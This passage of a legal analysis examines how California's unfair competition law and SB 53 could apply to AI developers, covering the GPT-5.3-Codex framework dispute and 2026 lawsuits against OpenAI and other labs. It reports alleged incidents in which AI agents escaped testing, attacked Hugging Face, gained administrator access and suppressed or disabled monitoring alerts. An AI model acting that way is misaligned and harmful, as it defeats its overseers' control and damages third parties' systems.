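The text of SB 53 mostly suggests that the attorney general's exclusive power to seek penalties doesn't block private UCL suits. The word "only" applies to the civil penalty, which private UCL plaintiffs can't seek in any case. Another clause preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law", and the UCL was existing law. The legislature can also bar such suits explicitly, as it did in the California Consumer Privacy Act, which provides that nothing in it may serve as the basis for a private suit under any other law. SB 53 has no such provision.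 A developer could reasonably respond that SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation, so the legislature knew how to create a private suit and chose not to create one for broken frameworks.

So SB 53 probably doesn't block private suits, though courts haven't settled the question. If they decide that it does, *Zhang* would still let private plaintiffs sue over misleading claims, which are illegal regardless of SB 53. Private plaintiffs couldn't sue a developer that broke its framework but misled nobody, though local prosecutors might still be able to. Steptoe cites a 2009 appeals decision that let local prosecutors use the UCL to pursue violations of a statute that only a state agency could otherwise enforce.

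### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An accusation against OpenAI in February 2026 shows how hard it can be to prove that a developer broke its framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan reported that the framework requires special safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

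OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' opinions to judge that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

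The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling on the accusation is known.

If the case did reach a judge, OpenAI could argue that its statement that it had complied was reasonable and made in good faith. It would have no such defense to the charge that it had failed to comply, so the judge would have to decide what the framework required. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favor the Midas Project. They also tend to give a narrow reading to laws that impose penalties, which would favor OpenAI. A framework is neither a contract nor a statute, so it is hard to predict which approach the judge would take.

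SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, but it must publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If the safety report explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had nothing further to publish. If the report narrowed the framework, OpenAI had changed its rules just as they became inconvenient, and a note in another document probably wouldn't satisfy the law. OpenAI could still argue that it had followed the rules as changed.

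### Conduct that is unfair but not false

The unfair ground is the broadest of the three and much the least predictable. California courts haven't agreed on what "unfair" means when consumers sue. In *Cel-Tech*, the California Supreme Court criticized the older definitions as too vague, but supplied a new one only for disputes between competitors. It had another chance in *Capito v. San Jose Healthcare System* (2024) and declined to choose. Judges use four main tests:

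- **Balancing:** the judge weighs the harm to the victim against the usefulness of the conduct and the business's reasons for it.
- **Public policy:** conduct is unfair if it offends an established public policy, or if it is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers.
- **Tethering:** a plaintiff who relies on public policy must tie it to a specific constitutional provision, statute or regulation.
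- **The *Camacho* test:** the injury must be substantial, consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. A California appeals court took this test from Section 5 in 2006.

Suppose a developer says nothing false but trains a model that it knows it may not be able to control. Under the balancing test, the result depends on how a judge weighs a small or unknown chance of an enormous disaster against large and fairly certain benefits. Experts disagree about that chance by orders of magnitude, so a judge could reach nearly any result. For that reason, judges will probably avoid applying the test. They can decline to hear UCL cases that would require them to make complex economic policy, and deciding whether to halt a major technology looks like making such policy.

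The *Camacho* test suits the plaintiffs better in one respect, because people who have never used a chatbot can't avoid an escaped model by choosing another product. Substantial injury is harder to show. The FTC has long treated a significant risk of concrete harm as enough, but not a speculative one. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs point to real incidents, such as AI agents that gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents establish that loss of control happens, but not how likely a catastrophe is, and the damage so far has been limited. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, the intruding agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

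Tethering looks like the strictest test, but it may work well for cyberattacks. California's computer crime law punishes people who knowingly access a system without permission. A developer that didn't know its agents had broken into a website may not have committed that crime, so the unlawful ground would be difficult. But a plaintiff could tie an unfairness claim to the same law's policy against break-ins. A federal judge accepted similar reasoning in a case against the e-cigarette company Juul, where laws against selling e-cigarettes to minors supported a claim about marketing to them. SB 53 provides a weaker tether for catastrophic risk in general. The legislature wrote in the law's opening findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the duties it imposed are mostly about transparency.

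*Capito* gives developers a useful defense. A patient complained that a hospital hadn't warned of a fee before treatment, and the court held that the hospital's compliance with state and federal disclosure rules defeated the claim under any of the tests. A developer that met all of SB 53's disclosure duties would make the same argument against a plaintiff who said it should have disclosed more. The defense is much less convincing when the complaint is about what the developer did, because describing a dangerous experiment publicly doesn't make it safe.

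Plaintiffs could also struggle to prove causation. In *In re Firearm Cases* (2005), California cities and counties accused gun companies of selling in ways that let weapons reach criminals. The appeals court required some causal link between the companies' practices and the harm, and the plaintiffs lost. A developer whose model helped a terrorist would likewise argue that the terrorist's own choices caused the harm. That argument would be harder to make if the model had acted on its own.

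The unfair ground is probably most useful when a company breaks its own internal policy. Steptoe notes a federal case in which a judge accepted an alleged violation of this kind as a basis for an unfairness claim. A developer that breaks its safety framework might therefore face such a claim even if it is too small for SB 53's framework rules to apply. The judge would compare the developer's conduct with its own standard, which is far easier than deciding how much risk humanity should accept.

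### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

Perhaps the best objection to the whole approach is that lawsuits could push developers toward vague claims, and lawyers are already giving advice that points that way. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) tells AI companies to check their public statements for words such as "all", "every" and "fully", which can turn a general message into a testable claim. It also suggests using plain language instead of technical terms.

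Their main example is Cruise, General Motors' driverless car company. Investors sued after one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. The judge allowed claims over Cruise's statement that its cars had "Level 4" autonomy, a term with a published technical definition, but not over the vaguer phrase "fully driverless".

The public is better off losing promises that a company never meant to keep, since they might lead people to trust the company too much. The harm is that an honest company may also stop describing safeguards that it expects to work but can't guarantee. Enforcers could reduce that harm by concentrating on claims about what a company has already done, which the company can check before publishing.

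SB 53 partly answers the objection because large developers can no longer stay silent on the topics it lists. Mandatory records also make vague reassurance riskier. In the Cruise case, the judge compared the company's public suggestion that its car stopped on impact with what regulators later learned. But outsiders will have trouble making the same comparison for AI because the incident reports and assessments of internal use that developers send to the state are exempt from California's public records law.

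But SB 53 doesn't require a framework to be any good. A developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and it can weaken them later if it publishes a justification. The act doesn't let the attorney general reject a justification for being unconvincing. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Since breaking the plan can now cost $1 million per violation, a cautious lawyer would recommend a plan that is easy to keep. Only a minimum standard for safeguards, which SB 53 doesn't set, would remove that incentive.

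## Who may sue, and what a court can order: the suits of November 2026

Under the UCL, only private plaintiffs have to show a loss of their own, and they can ask a court for less than prosecutors can:

| Plaintiff | Must show own loss? | Injunction | Restitution | Civil penalties | Surrender of profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2024 |
| District attorneys, some city and county lawyers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
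| Private plaintiffs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Nobody can get damages under the UCL. If a runaway AI agent wrecked a company's servers, the company would have to sue for its repair costs under another law. A judge decides UCL cases without a jury, even when the government seeks penalties, as the California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020).

### What prosecutors can ask for

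For AI safety, the injunction probably matters most. A judge could order a developer to correct a claim about its monitoring, or to stop running certain tests until the monitoring exists. Prosecutors can sometimes get an injunction before trial. If they show that they will probably win, judges presume that delay would hurt the public more than an early order would hurt the defendant, though the defendant can rebut this. Steptoe describes a recent case in which prosecutors won an early order against a company that paid homeowners small amounts to sign 40-year real estate listing agreements. Each violation of a UCL injunction can cost the defendant a further $6,000.

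Restitution returns the money a business took from people, which may be less than the business gained. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that the UCL didn't let a plaintiff recover profits that had never been the plaintiff's money. AB 1366, passed in 2023 and in force since January 2024, lets the attorney general, but no other plaintiff, ask for disgorgement, the surrender of profits from the violation. The money goes to a state fund for fraud victims. This could matter for AI because a developer that skimps on containment mostly gains time, which customers can't recover as restitution. It would be hard, though, to work out how much of the developer's profit came from the skimping.

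Civil penalties run up to $2,500 per violation, and the UCL doesn't define a violation. Two invented calculations show how much depends on the unit:

- If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation by each of two defendants, the maximum is 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000.
- If one defendant deceives a million users and each user counts as a violation, the maximum is 1,000,000 × $2,500, or $2.5 billion.

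Courts have counted violations in different ways. In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), an appeals court treated a newspaper advertisement as at least one violation, plus one for each person who read it or responded to it. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), about misleading price comparisons, the trial judge counted violations by the day and imposed about $6.8 million in penalties. The largest relevant award came in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), about pelvic mesh implants, where the appeals court upheld about $302 million, or $1,250 for each of some 240,000 misleading communications. It threw out the penalties for sales representatives' conversations with doctors because the state hadn't proved what the representatives said.

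A prosecutor who wanted the larger sum from an AI developer would therefore need evidence of how many people saw the claim. Visits to a sales page might supply it, but a monitoring promise on page 40 of a technical report has far fewer readers. The judge must also weigh the seriousness of the misconduct, how long it lasted, whether it was willful and the defendant's net worth. The constitutional ban on excessive fines caps the total. Settlements are often much smaller than the maximum. According to Steptoe, the streaming service Peacock paid $2 million in penalties over automatic renewals, and Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million over customers' privacy requests.

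### People v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. He objects to OpenAI's assurances about robust monitoring and secure sandboxes, and to its assurances that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight.

The main incident is the July attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes or omits safeguards from models while experimenting with them, despite knowing that they behave unpredictably. Removing safeguards can be a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it makes the promised containment more important.

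The allegation about OpenAI's safety framework looks like the strongest. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to implement the continuous, robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for. OpenAI's records should show when each monitoring system was running. OpenAI might answer, as it did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, that the framework requires less than critics think.

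The number of incidents is more striking but is weaker evidence by itself. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. A company that discloses 27 incidents hasn't necessarily claimed that there were no others, and it is often lawful not to disclose the rest. The gap would be good evidence of deception if OpenAI presented the 27 as a complete account, or kept describing its oversight as robust after learning of the others. The total also doesn't show how serious each incident was.

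Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure suggests that earlier assurances were too confident. It also helps OpenAI a little, since anyone who read it would have been harder to mislead afterwards.

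Bonta added a claim of public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public. This claim doesn't require a false statement, so the state could win on dangerous testing even if its deception claims fail. The remedy is abatement, an order to remove the hazard, which can be very expensive. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing its dangers, and required them to help pay for removing the hazard from older houses.

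But the attack on Hugging Face is over, while lead paint stays on the walls, so the state will have to show a continuing danger. That is probably why the complaint describes later incidents, including one in which experimental agents gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems. The state must also prove causation. In 2021 a California trial judge rejected a nuisance claim against opioid makers because local governments hadn't shown that misleading marketing led to improper prescriptions. The causal link is more direct here because OpenAI ran the agents itself.

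*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) says the remedies sought include an injunction, restitution of lost money, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from its allegedly risky practices. Restitution may be the least useful of these remedies. Hugging Face's clean-up costs wouldn't qualify, because that money never went to OpenAI, and subscribers would qualify only if they had paid for safety they didn't get. The complaint's title page cites the UCL and the nuisance statute but not SB 53, whose penalties per violation are up to 400 times as large.

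OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It said that since the attack it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. The first point is a weak defense to the deception claim, because a company can't excuse a false statement about its monitoring by showing that its competitors' monitoring is bad too. It is a better defense to the nuisance claim, where a judge has to decide what was reasonable. The later improvements could also persuade a judge that a sweeping injunction is unnecessary.

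The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated with the investigation. Bonta served a subpoena on September 30, and his office says it received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Much of the state's case depends on what OpenAI's staff knew and when, so the lawsuit may be worth bringing just for the power to demand internal documents and question employees under oath.

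### What a private plaintiff must have lost

Marc Kasky, the Californian who sued Nike, didn't claim to have lost anything. At the time, anyone could bring a UCL case on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused this by suing large numbers of small businesses over minor violations and offering to settle for cash. In November 2004 California's voters passed Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people who suffered an injury and lost money or property as a result of the violation, so Kasky couldn't bring the same case today.

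The required loss can be small. *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011) concerned locks labeled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts or had been partly assembled abroad. The California Supreme Court held that buyers have lost the money they spent on a product if they say they relied on its false label and wouldn't have bought it otherwise. The court rejected the manufacturer's argument that the buyers had got what they paid for, even though the locks worked.

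The rules on reliance come from *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), a suit by smokers over decades of cigarette advertising. The court held that the plaintiff who leads a class action must have actually relied on the deception, but other class members don't have to prove that they did. The deception needn't be the only reason for the purchase, or even the main one, and a plaintiff exposed to a long advertising campaign needn't identify the exact advertisements. Judges can infer reliance if the claim would matter to a reasonable consumer. Steptoe notes that in the 2025 case about "oil-free" moisturizer, a federal appeals court likewise said that buyers as a group could be presumed to have relied on the label.

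A plausible plaintiff would be someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot and can say they chose it over a rival partly because of its maker's safety claims. People who use the free version have a weaker case, because they gave the company data and attention instead of money, and judges disagree about when personal data counts as property. People who have never used the product can't say they bought it in reliance on the safety claims.

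Even a subscriber who wins might not get much. Restitution generally covers the difference between what customers paid and the value of what they received, and a chatbot sold with an exaggerated safety claim is still useful for tasks such as writing emails. If the safety claim added $1 to the monthly price, a subscriber would get back $12 for a year. Lawyers can seek restitution for millions of people at once, and they often add a claim under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which, unlike the Unfair Competition Law, allows damages in consumer sales. Customer contracts may require private arbitration, but under *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) they can't take away the right to seek an injunction that protects the public.

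Advocacy groups usually haven't bought anything in reliance on a safety claim, so they need another kind of loss. *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023) provides one. The association, which represents doctors, objected to an Aetna policy that discouraged referrals outside the insurer's network. It said that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising doctors about it. The California Supreme Court held that staff time of this kind can count as lost money or property if the organization:

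1. had a genuine mission before the dispute;
2. spent the resources responding to a practice that threatened that mission; and
3. would have had those costs apart from the lawsuit and the preparation for it.

An organization can't sue over its members' losses, and what it pays lawyers to bring the suit doesn't count as a loss of its own. A developer could also ask for a narrower reading of the Aetna case by citing *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court said that an organization can't "spend its way into standing" in federal court. California judges don't have to follow federal standing rules, but Proposition 64 borrowed the phrase "injury in fact" from them.

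### The coalition's suit

The nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued on November 12, four days before the attorney general did. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two companies in SpaceX's AI business. A public interest law nonprofit had already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, but the coalition is asking for much more.

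EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the two orders the nonprofits want. The first would bar the defendants from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than their best system on the day of the complaint. The second would bar them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

The coalition's theory of standing closely follows the Aetna case. Dino (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies*, reports that the organizations say the advance of AI forced them to divert resources from planned work. They will need to give details, such as which projects they dropped and how many hours they spent. Public Citizen has existed since 1971, so it had a mission before this dispute. A group founded to warn about AI will have to explain how warning about AI took resources beyond its usual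 work, although the Aetna decision doesn't disqualify spending just because it serves the group's purpose. The case can probably continue if one of the four groups establishes standing.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful: recursive self-improvement by AI systems, the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and the deployment of systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The coalition of nonprofits argues that these practices create a public nuisance because they endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, including computers.

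Borrowing nuisance law in this way carries a risk because California's Civil Code lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to that person, "but not otherwise". *Rose v. Bank of America* forbids using the UCL to get around an express limit, and the defendants can argue that the coalition is doing so. The coalition could respond that its diverted resources are a special injury, or that the limit applies only to nuisance suits, not UCL suits.

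None of the five practices is a misleading statement. The coalition treats the developers' most alarming public statements as true, which would make it difficult to argue that the developers deceived the public about the danger. A developer accused of hiding catastrophic risk could cite the warnings in the coalition's complaint in its defense.

A narrower claim of deception would be consistent with those warnings, because a company can tell the truth about how dangerous its models are and still exaggerate how well it contains them. Bonta takes this approach in his complaint. He says that OpenAI has been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and uses the warnings to show that the company knew why containment mattered. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs nearly make the same argument when they allege that the developers know of no reliable way to control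 their systems. But a watchdog that never believed a company's assurances can hardly say that it relied on them, so the plaintiffs were probably sensible to leave deception aside.

The warnings are also weaker evidence of danger than they sound. Sam Altman made the quoted 2015 remarks before OpenAI existed. Dario Amodei's 25 percent is a personal estimate about the future of AI as a whole, not a measure of the risk from Anthropic or from the next model. The coalition therefore needs independent experts and the record of actual incidents. Using executives' candor against them may also lead companies to stop giving warnings.

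The requested injunction would be hard to write and harder to enforce. A judge would need a test for "more capable" that can handle a model that is better at programming but worse at biology, and experts to apply the test to every new version. The order would bind only the defendants, so other American developers and all the Chinese ones could continue. The coalition argues that competition among the five pushes them toward ever more capable systems. A court order would address this by restraining them all at once. A private agreement to slow down could violate antitrust law, and Bot Mutiny notes that another lawsuit already accuses four AI companies of making one.

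A judge who found the evidence convincing could issue a much narrower order than a general freeze, such as one against running certain tests on systems connected to the internet. The narrower order would fit the proven incidents better.

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies didn't immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). No defendant had filed a response by November 13, and no ruling in either November case is known.

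### Florida and the eight states

Florida's June suit started with a more ordinary consumer complaint, that ChatGPT harms its users. The Florida Attorney General relies on the common law and the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The act allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's maximum, but only for willful violations. Unlike the UCL, it also lets the state recover consumers' actual damages.

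In September Florida moved to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, which is closer to what the coalition wants. Claims Journal reported in mid-November that the motion was still pending. After Florida filed it, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The pause ended on October 1, according to Headwaters Wire's account of the California complaint.

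Eight other states sued OpenAI in October in courts around the country. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. The alleged injuries are much easier to prove than a future catastrophe because they have already happened to identifiable people. But they have little to do with self-improving AI, and a judge may well ask why they justify restricting how OpenAI builds its next model.
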